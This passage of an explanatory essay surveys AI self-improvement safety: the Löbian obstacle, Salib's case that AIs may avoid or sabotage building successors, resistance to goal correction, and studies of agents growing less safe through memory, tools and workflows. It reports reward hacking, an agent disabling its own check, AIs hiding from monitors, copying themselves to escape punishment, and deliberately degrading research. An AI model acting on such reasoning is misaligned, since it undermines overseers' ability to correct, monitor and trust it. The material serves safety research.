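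2. The parent proves that the successor will work this way. It now knows that the successor will have a proof of safety for everything it does.
3. To conclude that those actions really will be safe, the parent also needs to know that whatever the logical system proves is true.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that about itself. It can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S.

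The parent can therefore verify a successor's action only by itself proving that the action is safe, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

Löb's theorem shows that a system's trust in its own proofs can cause a problem, even though such trust sounds harmless. Let S be "the red button is safe", and suppose the system accepts that if it can prove S, then S is true. Any system strong enough for arithmetic can express a sentence L that means "if the system can prove L, then S is true".

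Let L be the statement "If the system can prove L, the red button is safe." Suppose the system can prove L. It can then also prove that it has proved L, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together these give it a proof that the red button is safe, and since it trusts its proofs, the button is safe. The system has now shown that if it can prove L, the button is safe. This is L itself, so the system has proved L and concludes that the button is safe. The argument uses no facts about the button, so it would prove any action safe, however disastrous.

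One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker logical system, which the parent can trust. But each generation can then prove less than the one before, so this works for only a limited number of generations. Another way is to let the agent trust its future self without proof. *Embedded Agency* warns that such an agent may put things off forever. If it has to press a button someday, it can leave the job to tomorrow's self every day and never press it.

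*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, but the machine would then not fully fit Omohundro's definition, in which the system can change everything. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead constructs two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. It also finds that most standard models of agents in game theory and computer science use logics that do not avoid it.

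*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proof is worth the effort. An agent can prove things about the world only from assumptions about what the world is probably like and how reliable its memory is. If those assumptions are arbitrary, its proofs are no more reliable than ordinary statistical estimates.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if the agent would not prefer to modify that self when it had the chance.

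Researchers have proved that an agent has no reason to modify itself if it chooses its whole plan in advance, including a response to everything it might observe. The proof assumes that the agent's reward depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. The researchers were not satisfied with this result because such an agent leaves no decisions to its later self, so it never has to trust that self.

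An agent that decides case by case is more realistic, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing for choosing one of each. If it expects to choose red the other time, red is worth $5 and green is worth nothing, so it may choose red both times.

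Such an agent would have a reason to change how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues' simplest proof for agents of this kind assumes that such failures never happen, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

Today's AI systems do not need proofs before they act, so the Löbian obstacle has not limited them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Developers can base such trust on tests, but tests give evidence only about what they measure. For example, an agent could pass the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding tests regardless of its goals.

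### Would an AI want a smarter successor?

Salib argued in a May 2024 paper that an AI may prefer not to build a successor if it cannot be sure of the successor's goals. People fear AI systems that are more capable than they are and have different goals, and he argues that an AI would have the same reason to fear an improved version of itself.

An AI that copies its goal into a new system may still produce a system that pursues a different outcome. Suppose the AI's goal is to maximise the number of paper clips that it makes itself. A copy with the same goal will try to maximise the number that the copy makes, so the two will compete for steel.

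Training a successor on the same task may not help either, because AI systems sometimes learn a different goal from the one their training rewards. Salib cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Similarly, a paper-clip AI might learn the goal of bending metal and then train a successor whose goal is casting it. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would be a failure by the original's goal.

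An AI cannot simply copy what it has learned to value into a new design, because nobody can yet find those values among billions of parameters. Making exact copies of itself or moving to faster hardware would be safer, though Salib thinks even these changes could lead to conflicting goals.

Whether an AI improves itself then depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib works through all six possible orders:

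| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves itself, then pauses when it sees the risk | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it has all three abilities | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
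| Align, improve, see risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AI to gain easier abilities first. Most people can understand the risk from AI, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. This order of difficulty points to the third row of the table. He therefore predicts that progress will level off once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". If alignment were easier than improving AI, the last two rows would become more likely, but people would then probably solve alignment soon too.

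The economist Joshua Gans had already formally modelled an AI with reasons not to improve itself. By Salib's account, Gans assumes that the AI can improve only by creating a narrower system that specialises in gaining power, and that it cannot align that system. Under these assumptions, improvement means creating a powerful rival, so the AI has a reason to hold back. The assumptions are very restrictive, since an AI that can make its own code faster can improve without creating such a system.

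Salib drops both assumptions, but his argument still requires the risk to outweigh the gain. Suppose an upgrade would raise the chess machine's expected wins from 100 to 1,000. The upgrade is worth accepting even with an 89% chance that the new machine will abandon chess, because 0.11 × 1,000 = 110. If the machine's developers plan to replace it soon, and its expected wins without the upgrade are only 10, a 2% chance that the new machine will keep pursuing chess is enough.

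Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive, and he treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it also has less to lose by taking the risk of building its own successor, which weakens the prediction of a plateau.

Both arguments also concern an AI that decides for itself whether to improve. At present developers decide, and they train the next model whether or not the current one would approve. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI past human ability without any self-improving AI. He also excludes from his argument systems that have no awareness of their own goals, even if people use them to improve AI.

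METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but people were still making the decisions, so the finding doesn't refute him. It does show that research can speed up whether or not the models have any reason to build successors.

If a model did fear its successor, it might deliberately do bad work when asked to help build one. Salib suggests that AIs could corrupt data, add bugs or produce misleading results, and that this might protect humanity from superintelligence. But developers would be relying on systems that secretly worked against them, and AIs could use the same methods to block research that would make AI safer.

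### Fixed mistakes or drifting goals

Goal preservation helps only if the designers chose the right goal. Consider the chess program that could win three more games by stealing computer time. Suppose its designers forgot to penalise theft and now want to add the penalty. With the penalty, the program would win three fewer games, which is worse by its present goal. A realistic agent would therefore resist the correction, for the same reason it would resist having its goal changed to collecting stamps.

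Having the system learn its goals from people over time may not avoid this problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to stop learning, because any future change looks like a loss when judged by its current goals.

The result that errors in a goal don't grow is only partly reassuring, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the utility function is nearly right in every possible situation. A utility function that leaves out theft may be nearly right during a chess game and completely wrong when the program has a chance to break into a computer.

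If a system does not preserve its goals, its designers' tests of the original version may be a poor guide to what it becomes. The system may also become harder for society to restrain. A fine deters an agent only if it takes away something the agent values. Once the hedonistic chess program has rewritten its utility function to return 1 whatever happens, no fine can lower its utility. An agent with stable goals is easier to deter, but it will resist society's attempts to correct those goals.

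Some researchers hope to avoid both problems by making systems corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from people. Demski and colleagues describe this as an AI trusting humans, so that it has no incentive to prevent or manipulate their attempts to change it. The AI would have to stay corrigible through every modification while leaving its other goals open to change. Tětek and colleagues considered the problem far from solved in 2020, and in 2025 Demski and colleagues wrote that theorems like theirs still had "a long way to go" before they could offer significant practical advice.

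## How safety changes in agents that learn from their own behaviour

The theorems on goal preservation describe idealised agents that judge each change to themselves by a utility function. The learning agents in use today instead consist of a language model with some software around it, and they update themselves by rules that their developers wrote. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how the safety of such agents changes as they learn. It usually got worse, even when nobody attacked the agent and it learned only from harmless tasks.

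### The loop and its four pathways

A self-evolving agent is a language-model agent that updates itself from its own experience. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the process as a loop:

1. The agent receives a task or makes one up.
2. It works on the task and leaves a record of what it saw and did.
3. It gets feedback, such as a test result, a customer's rating or its own critique.
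4. An update rule uses the record and the feedback to change the agent.
5. The changed agent takes on the next task.

The agent's update can be written as θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where θ is the agent before the update, τ is the record of its behaviour, r is the feedback, f is the update rule and θ′ is the agent afterwards. Designers choose f to make the agent perform as well as possible over many tasks. If the feedback measures only performance, the loop does not penalise updates for making the agent less safe.

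An update can change four parts of the agent:

- the model, meaning the parameters of the language model itself;
- the memory, which holds notes on past tasks for the agent to look up;
- the tools, which are programs that the agent writes or downloads;
- the workflow, which is the series of steps that leads to an answer.

Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when this process leads to unintended harm, and they looked for it in each of the four pathways.

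### Forgetting safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, usually towards the end of training. Further training can weaken the effect of this refusal training, even when the model generates its own training data. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. Shao and colleagues compared several models before and after this process and found that all of them had become less safe. They also trained two of the smaller models themselves for 200 steps, tested them every ten, and found that safety declined gradually.

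Safety fell even when the problems the models invented and trained on contained no explicitly harmful material. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow, so almost any later training can erode it.

Researchers found a more visible change in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks. Before practising, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer recognised the websites as a risk. This is known as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill as it learns a new one.

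A short course of safety training after self-training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses only slightly, from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

### Learning from past success

An agent with a memory can become less safe without any change to its model. The largest drop in safety that Shao and colleagues measured was in SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B model. For three rounds, the agent worked on software repair problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% without its notes and 54.4% with them. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the agent carried out, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining 25%, the agent with notes neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

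The notes may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also changed the instructions. They told the agent without notes only that it was a helpful coding assistant, but they also encouraged the agent with notes to use its past successes to complete the current task. Telling the agent instead to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9% and lowered the attack success rate to 13.1%.

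The same study includes a customer service agent that learned to give refunds too freely. Simulated customers brought it questions and complaints for 100 rounds and rated its replies. Every ten rounds, the researchers checked its behaviour on ten test questions. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that, shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund request. It had concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and it began offering them to customers who had not asked.

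Shao and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. To see how common it was, they wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent memories of three past successes and three past failures. In one case, a medical agent reassured a gunshot victim and suggested deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made bad choices in more than 60% of cases, but none did so without the memories.

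However, the researchers wrote these memories themselves to make a bad choice look successful. The service agent's prompt also defined success as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90, so an agent that gave unnecessary refunds was partly following instructions. The 60% figure shows how strongly a misleading memory can affect an agent, but not how often agents develop such memories on their own.

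Shortcuts can also make an agent worse at its job. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models maths problems to solve with either a coding tool or unaided reasoning. Models lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning unaided. They earned 1.2 points for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

A model that can solve an easy problem either way earns 1.0 point without the tool and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, using the tool lowers the score by the same 0.5 points, so it is worth using if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5/5, or 10 percentage points. A sensible agent would therefore use the tool only on hard problems.

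After practising on as few as five easy problems, the models used the tool less on hard ones too. Han and colleagues had trained one version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool when appropriate. Its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3% in a version without that training, so the trained version ended up less accurate.

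Han and colleagues describe this as a tipping point at which experience overrides alignment. That is a strong description of a model that stops using a helpful tool. Its goal may have been a high score throughout, and it may have applied a lesson from easy problems to problems where the lesson did not fit. The paper also reports experiments in which bad habits spread through groups of agents.

### Why harmless experience makes agents less safe

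The refund agent learned from a bad decision that earned a good rating, but agents can become less safe even when they learn only from harmless tasks, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues showed in April 2026 in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents based on seven models collect notes from ordinary web browsing and household tasks, without changing the models' parameters. They then tested the agents on harmful requests from three test sets. The attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and test set, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

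Longer prompts can make language models less reliable, so the notes might have done damage just by taking up space. To check, the researchers removed the notes and padded the agent's general instructions to the same length. These are the attack success rates for the web browsing test, in a version of the experiment where agents kept adding notes as they worked:

| Model | Before learning | With notes | With padding instead |
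|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The padding made little difference, so the content of the notes must have been responsible. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what they call execution bias. The notes describe how to get things done and contain no examples of declining a task. Each note may be harmless on its own, but together they make the agent more likely to act than refuse. Giving GPT-4o more notes at a time made it less safe.

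Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. The researchers read cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 38.9% of the household cases for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the notes mainly fixed the format of its output. It had previously done no harm because its commands did not work, not because it had refused. A test that counts such failures as safe behaviour will exaggerate how cautious the agent was originally.

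Notes about acting may make an agent too willing to act, so the researchers tested whether notes about refusing would offset this. They let agents learn from 50 harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. When the memory included refusals, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agents also began refusing harmless requests. When the memory contained only examples of carrying out the harmful tasks, safety kept getting worse.

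### Tools that persist and workflows that choose the worst answer

An agent that saves its tools also saves any flaws in them. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an ordinary archive file, and many agents wrote a small program to do it. The second task was to unpack another archive, which could contain a file path leading outside the intended folder. A program that does not check for such paths could let the archive overwrite system files.

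Across eight models, agents handled 65.5% of the later tasks unsafely. The rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In some of these cases the saved tool was flawed, and in others the agent skipped a safety check when using a sound tool.

Agents were even worse at inspecting other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful of six models refused only 7.28% of the time, rising to 69% when the prompt told it to assess whether each project was safe.

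These two experiments do not show that learning made the agents more careless, because neither compared the agents with their earlier versions. An agent that never learned could write the same bad program, but it would not save the program and reuse it in a riskier situation.

In the workflow experiment, a system named AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to arrange the steps of a coding agent. It started with a single step that wrote an answer. The best arrangement it found wrote three answers separately and chose among them. The agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though the change looks harmless.

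The selection step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, and working malware is more detailed than a refusal. Suppose each of the three answers has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the agent refuses only if all three are refusals. It would then refuse about 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. Three answers to the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the example shows that a system can become much less safe even if its language model behaves exactly as before.

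Adding a reminder about safety to the selection step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

### Did learning cause the failures?

Most of these experiments compare average scores before and after learning. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison does not show that self-evolution caused any particular failure. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so an agent may fail after learning for reasons unrelated to what it learned.

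The objection matters little for the drop in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4%, which is far too large to be due to chance. It matters more for rises of two or three points, and for anyone who wants to know which lesson made the agent less safe.

Das and colleagues compared each learning agent with an otherwise identical one that could not learn. The agents worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to the user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The learning agent first did a series of ordinary tasks and used the feedback to change its standing instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched off learning and gave both agents the same safety tests. For example, an agent that had learned to combine records for a medical appointment might be tested on what it would tell an employer.

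The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while their non-learning twins failed none. The twins' perfect score is largely a result of how the researchers chose the tests. They started with tests that an agent without learning had passed, then reworded them in search of versions that only the learning agent would fail. The learning agents completed more of the tasks than the twins did, 47.2% against 35.7%.

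A fairer comparison includes all the versions they tried along the way. Out of 3,435 attempts each, the learning agents failed 1,105 times and the twins 833 times, or 32% against 24%. These totals break down as follows:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the learning agent failed | 514 |
| Only the twin failed | 242 |

If learning made no difference, the number of tests failed only by the learning agent (514) and the number failed only by its twin (242) should be about equal. The gap is much too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. But the twin's 242 failures also show that a single pair of runs proves little. If bad luck affected both agents equally, it would account for about 242 of the learning agent's 514 failures, leaving about 272 due to learning. Even this estimate may be too high, because the search favoured tests that the learning agent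 would fail.

Changes to tools were the most dangerous. Das and colleagues found failures in 55.8% of the final tests for agents that could change their tools, compared with 38.8% for those that could change their standing instructions and 37.1% for those that could change their memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Agents often rewrote their standing instructions to turn advice that had helped once into a rule for every future task, and the new rule then took priority over an earlier safety rule.

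The researchers also tested a monitor that read the agent's reasoning before it answered. With one model, Kimi K2.5, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs for memory and standing instructions, but only 54.8% for tools. An agent's reasoning can look safe if the flaw is hidden in the code of a tool it is about to use.

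The evaluation relied heavily on Kimi K2.5, which revised the tasks and judged the results, and was also one of the three models tested. Comparing an agent with its twin links a failure only to learning as a whole. To trace the failure to one note or tool, researchers would need a second twin that had learned everything else.

### Trusting outdated tests

An agent can also become unsafe because the world changes and the tests do not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with a program that checks whether a user has permission before each protected action:

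1. To save time, a language model rewrites the program so that it stores the answer and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The new program passes every test and costs less to run.
2. The service later introduces delegated permission, under which one person's access depends on a grant held by someone else.
3. Someone revokes that grant. The user no longer has permission, but the version number of their token has not changed.
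4. The new program relies on the stored answer and keeps acting without permission. The original program checks every time, so it still behaves correctly.

Nothing about the new program changed between passing the tests and becoming unsafe. It had relied on an assumption that used to be true.

Zhang and colleagues ran a set of experiments on such changes. Language models repeatedly rewrote programs to make them more efficient, and each program had to pass a full set of tests. The researchers then introduced a new permission rule. In one experiment, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to make the opposite mistake, failing to do things that were still allowed, while Qwen3 Coder's remained correct.

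More surprisingly, unsafe programs stayed in use after better tests had exposed them. Zhang and colleagues produced 48 histories, each a long series of rewrites, using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine, including its archive of scored programs, and parts of a similar system. In 22 histories, the system kept choosing an unsafe program up to the hundredth round, although the archive always contained a correct one. It still ranked programs by scores from before the rule changed, which favoured the unsafe program.

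GPT-5.6 Sol had written all 22 of these programs, but the same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a separate experiment with Casbin, an existing program for managing permissions. There, old scores kept an unsafe program in use in 12 of 24 histories.

A score can also mislead if the agent has interfered with the measurement. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a run in which an agent improved its score by disabling part of the check instead of fixing the problem it was meant to detect. Repeating a test does not help if the agent can change the test. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by keeping a record of each program's actions that was independent of the program.

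### Rechecking and rolling back

The obvious fix for old scores is to retest the stored programs. When Zhang and colleagues did this in the 48 histories, the system chose a correct program every time on the main tests. It often did not need to write new code because a good program was already in the archive.

It matters which programs the system rechecks. A self-improving system makes two choices in each round: which program to run, and which program to rewrite next. The researchers tried rechecking for each choice separately. The table shows how many of 72 histories ended with an unsafe program in use:

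| What the system rechecked | Unsafe on the main tests | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|
| Neither program | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program to rewrite | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program to run | 0 | 2 |
| Both programs | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the program to be rewritten had no effect on safety, because the unsafe program kept running while the system worked on a better one. The two remaining failures in the third row show the limits of any fixed set of tests. The programs had passed every test the researchers thought to include, but failed when familiar events occurred in a new combination.

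Even a system that tests its current program may keep using that program after it fails. Many systems replace the current program only when a new one passes, so if every proposed replacement also fails, the failed program stays in use. This happened in 14 cases in one experiment, leaving an unsafe program in use. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14.

The original program was often a better starting point for repairs as well. The researchers asked language models to fix 42 programs that had become unsafe, either by editing the failed program or by starting again from the original. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they started from the original. Starting from the original helped less with some models, which could repair the failed program directly.

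Going back to the original gives up all the improvements made since, and the original may fail under new rules. Validated rollback is more flexible. The system searches its archive for a program that passes the current tests, and pauses if it finds none. In the main experiment, every history that used validated rollback ended with a fully correct program. On average, these programs still cost over 43% less to run than the originals, excluding the cost of testing, which could cancel the savings for a program that runs only a few times.

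These are good results, but the researchers had advantages that developers of more general agents would lack. They began with a correct program, knew exactly what it was allowed to do, and could write tests for it. Tests can check whether a permission is valid, but a test for whether an assistant is being discreet with someone's medical records is much harder to write. Rollback also requires something outside the agent to control the tests, the archive and the decision about what to run. Omohundro's self-improving system, which can change every part of itself, could change these controls too.

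### Habits or goals?

None of these studies shows that an agent acquired a new goal. An agent whose notes favour action may do harm without wanting to, and a program that relies on an old permission has no goals. When an agent becomes less safe only because of its memory, its model is unchanged, so deleting the notes restores the original behaviour. Self-training does change the model, but researchers measured only whether the model still refused harmful requests and avoided risks.

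The agents' reasoning in Das and colleagues' study also points towards habit. After learning, Kimi K2.5 left unresolved 46.6% of the risks that came up in its reasoning, compared with 27.8% for its twin. It was also more likely to repeat claims it could not support and to plan to reveal information it should have left out. This looks like a loss of care rather than a new goal. The experiments did not test whether agents would pursue their new behaviour in unfamiliar situations where it brought no reward, or try to stop people from correcting them, either of which would be stronger evidence of a changed goal.

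These studies also provide little evidence about the most capable systems or long periods of learning. Many of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest belong to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 30% of the final tests in SEABench, compared with 60.8% for Kimi K2.5, so the problem affects some models less than others. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote most of the programs that became unsafe when the permission rules changed.

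The longest experiments with memory ran for about 800 steps. Zhao and colleagues found that in shorter runs safety fell quickly and then levelled off without recovering, but in their longest runs it kept declining. An assistant that someone uses every day could pass 800 steps within weeks.

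## The argument that social consequences can restrain an AI without values

Designers who cannot count on an agent to stay safe as it learns might still count on its interest in avoiding trouble. In his talk of November 2007, Omohundro argued that society could make even an AI with no morals behave. His argument has three premises:

1. A rational agent chooses its actions by their expected consequences, which include what other agents will do to it in return.
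2. Society can reliably punish harmful behaviour.
3. The punishment can cost the agent more than it hoped to gain.

If all three are true, harmful acts have a lower expected utility than good behaviour, and the agent behaves well without caring about anyone.

The first premise is true almost by definition for an agent that maximises expected utility, but it is false for systems that do not weigh consequences, such as a program that keeps relying on a permission someone has revoked. A fine would not deter that program, though it might persuade the developers to test the program more often. Whether the other two premises hold depends on the agent's strength relative to the society around it, which self-improvement can change.

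### Are psychopaths a good comparison?

As evidence, Omohundro said that apparently 3% of humans have no conscience, yet society keeps nearly everyone civil, with occasional exceptions such as serial killers.

The research on psychopaths is less encouraging. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that psychopathic criminals reoffend much more often than other criminals. They also cite a study suggesting that therapy can make psychopaths more dangerous, because they use their improved social skills to manipulate people, though they note that another researcher is more hopeful. The reoffending figures don't refute Omohundro, because they cover only people whom the threat of punishment had already failed to stop, and leave out any psychopaths who obey the law out of self-interest. But they suggest that punishment is less dependable against people without a conscience.

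A bigger weakness in the comparison is that none of the conditions that restrain a human psychopath need apply to a self-improving AI. The psychopath lives among a large majority of people who have a conscience, and those people staff the police and the courts. He is no stronger than they are. He has one body, which a prison can hold, and he wants money and freedom, which a court can take away.

### When misconduct stops paying

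The economist Gary Becker worked out the standard account of how large and how reliable punishment must be to deter human crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. He thought criminals need not differ from other people in their basic motives, only in their costs and benefits. His theory suits an AI without values because it does not rely on anyone having a conscience.

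He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money and p is the probability of conviction. For an agent that values each dollar equally, this simplifies to Y − p × f. If the agent would otherwise gain nothing, misconduct stops paying when p × f is greater than Y, meaning that the chance of punishment times the penalty exceeds the gain.

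Take an offence that brings in 100 and carries a penalty of 300. It stops paying once the chance of punishment exceeds one third. The table shows what happens at other probabilities:

| Chance of punishment | Value of the offence with a penalty of 300 | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −50 | more than 200 |
| 1/3 | 0 | more than 300 |
| 0.2 | 40 | more than 500 |
| 0.01 | 97 | more than 10,000 |

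If an AI gets better at hiding and its chance of punishment falls from 0.5 to 0.2, it now gains 40 on average from an offence that used to lose it 50. To deter the offence again, society must raise the penalty above 500 or detect offences more often.

Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe certainty of punishment deters crime better than severity does, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained this. For the agent in the table, only the product of the probability and severity of punishment matters, so in principle society could always make up for poor detection with harsher penalties.

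Becker's theory also suggests the gentler approach of making honest work pay better. If the agent could earn 60 honestly in the same time, the offence would have to be worth more than 60 to tempt it. With a penalty of 300 and a 0.2 chance of punishment, the offence is worth only 40, so the agent stays honest. This works less well for software because an AI, unlike a person, might do both at once by running one copy that works and another that steals.

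Becker looked for the level of enforcement that would minimise the total cost to society, not the level that would eliminate crime. Because enforcement is expensive (in 1965, American police and courts spent an average of about $500 on each reported major felony), this usually means leaving some offenders unpunished. That is sensible for burglary, but much less so for an offence that could end humanity's control over the future, because society would need to prevent even one attempt from succeeding.

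### What self-improvement does to the numbers

A more capable system can usually do more with stolen resources, so it may gain more from misconduct. With a penalty of 300 and a 0.5 chance of punishment, society can deter any theft worth less than 150, but it can't deter an AI that has learned to make 200 from the same theft.

Detection may also become harder. Das and colleagues' monitor caught about 90% of harmful outputs that came from changed memory, but only 54.8% of those that came from changed tools. For an offence worth 100, that drop raises the penalty needed to deter it from about 111 to about 182. The researchers did not report that those agents were trying to hide anything, and an agent that was trying might be caught less often.

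Reliable detection is not enough to restrain an offender who never answers for the harm or has too little to lose. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court, from the "judgment-proof" one, who cannot pay. A self-improving AI could be both disappearing and judgment-proof.

An AI can escape punishment more easily by copying itself. Suppose shutting down a single AI would set its goal back by 300 units. If ten copies share the goal and the work equally, shutting down the one that broke the rules would set the goal back by only 30, and with a 0.5 chance of punishment the expected loss is 15. If the other nine can take over its work, the loss is close to zero. The authorities could threaten to shut down every copy, but they would have to find them all first.

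The judgment-proof problem limits how far society can raise a penalty. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that liability stops adding to deterrence once it exceeds what the person owns. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 liability the same as one with a $30,000 liability. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

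An AI can lose only what it has and values. If the chess machine expects to win 100 more games, punishment can take away at most 100 wins. If the chance of punishment is 0.2 and the machine keeps whatever it gained, the threat deters only offences that gain it fewer than 20 extra wins. If its developers plan to replace it soon and it expects only 10 more wins, the limit falls to 2. The practice of retiring models every few months therefore weakens any threat against the models themselves.

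Shavell also found that a negligence rule can deter people with limited assets more than strict liability does. Strict liability makes people pay for any harm they cause, while a negligence rule makes them pay only if they took too little care. Suppose someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm, and a $2,000 precaution would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, it saves that person only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so they skip it. Under a negligence rule, taking the precaution removes their liability entirely, which saves them 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so they take it.

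For a self-improving AI, a comparable precaution might be to submit every change for testing before using it. A rule that punished an AI for skipping the test could work even if the AI had little to lose. But someone would have to be able to tell whether the AI had skipped the test, which is easier if it cannot alter the test records.

Finally, the system may change its goals. The hedonistic chess program, which no fine can deter, is the extreme case, but smaller changes can also weaken deterrence. A fine means little to a system whose new goal doesn't require money, and delayed punishment has less effect on a system that discounts the future heavily. If each step into the future reduces the value of a loss by 10%, a penalty of 300 with a 0.5 chance of punishment counts as 150 when it is immediate but only about 98 after four steps, which is less than the gain from an offence worth 100. A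 fast AI could take far more than four steps before a court opened the case.

### Cooperation or a bid for power

Omohundro's chess machine resists being unplugged because it has nothing to lose by resisting. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asked how such drives would affect an AI that could also do fairly well by cooperating. He argued that they are less threatening when the AI might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it, because aggression is then less likely to succeed and the AI has less reason to try it.

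On Shulman's account, the AI compares the expected utility of cooperation with that of aggression, which may succeed or fail. Let C be the value of cooperating, S the value of success, F the value of failure and q the chance of success. The AI attacks if

q × S + (1 − q) × F > C, which means q > (C − F)/(S − F).

The numbers below are invented, with failure worth 0 throughout:

| The AI's situation | Cooperation | Success | Chance of success needed |
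|---|---|---|---|
| Its owner will unplug it anyway | 0 | 1,000 | anything above 0% |
| It gets a small share of resources | 100 | 1,000 | above 10% |
| It gets a large share | 500 | 1,000 | above 50% |
| It wants little and gets nearly all of it | 95 | 100 | above 95% |
| It can always use more | 500 | 1,000,000 | above 0.05% |

Shulman drew two practical suggestions from this, in case nobody can build a robustly safe AI. Developers could build systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, as in the fourth row. People could also make commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. These commitments must be credible, because an AI that expects people to break their promise will treat the offer as worthless, leaving it in the situation described in the first row.

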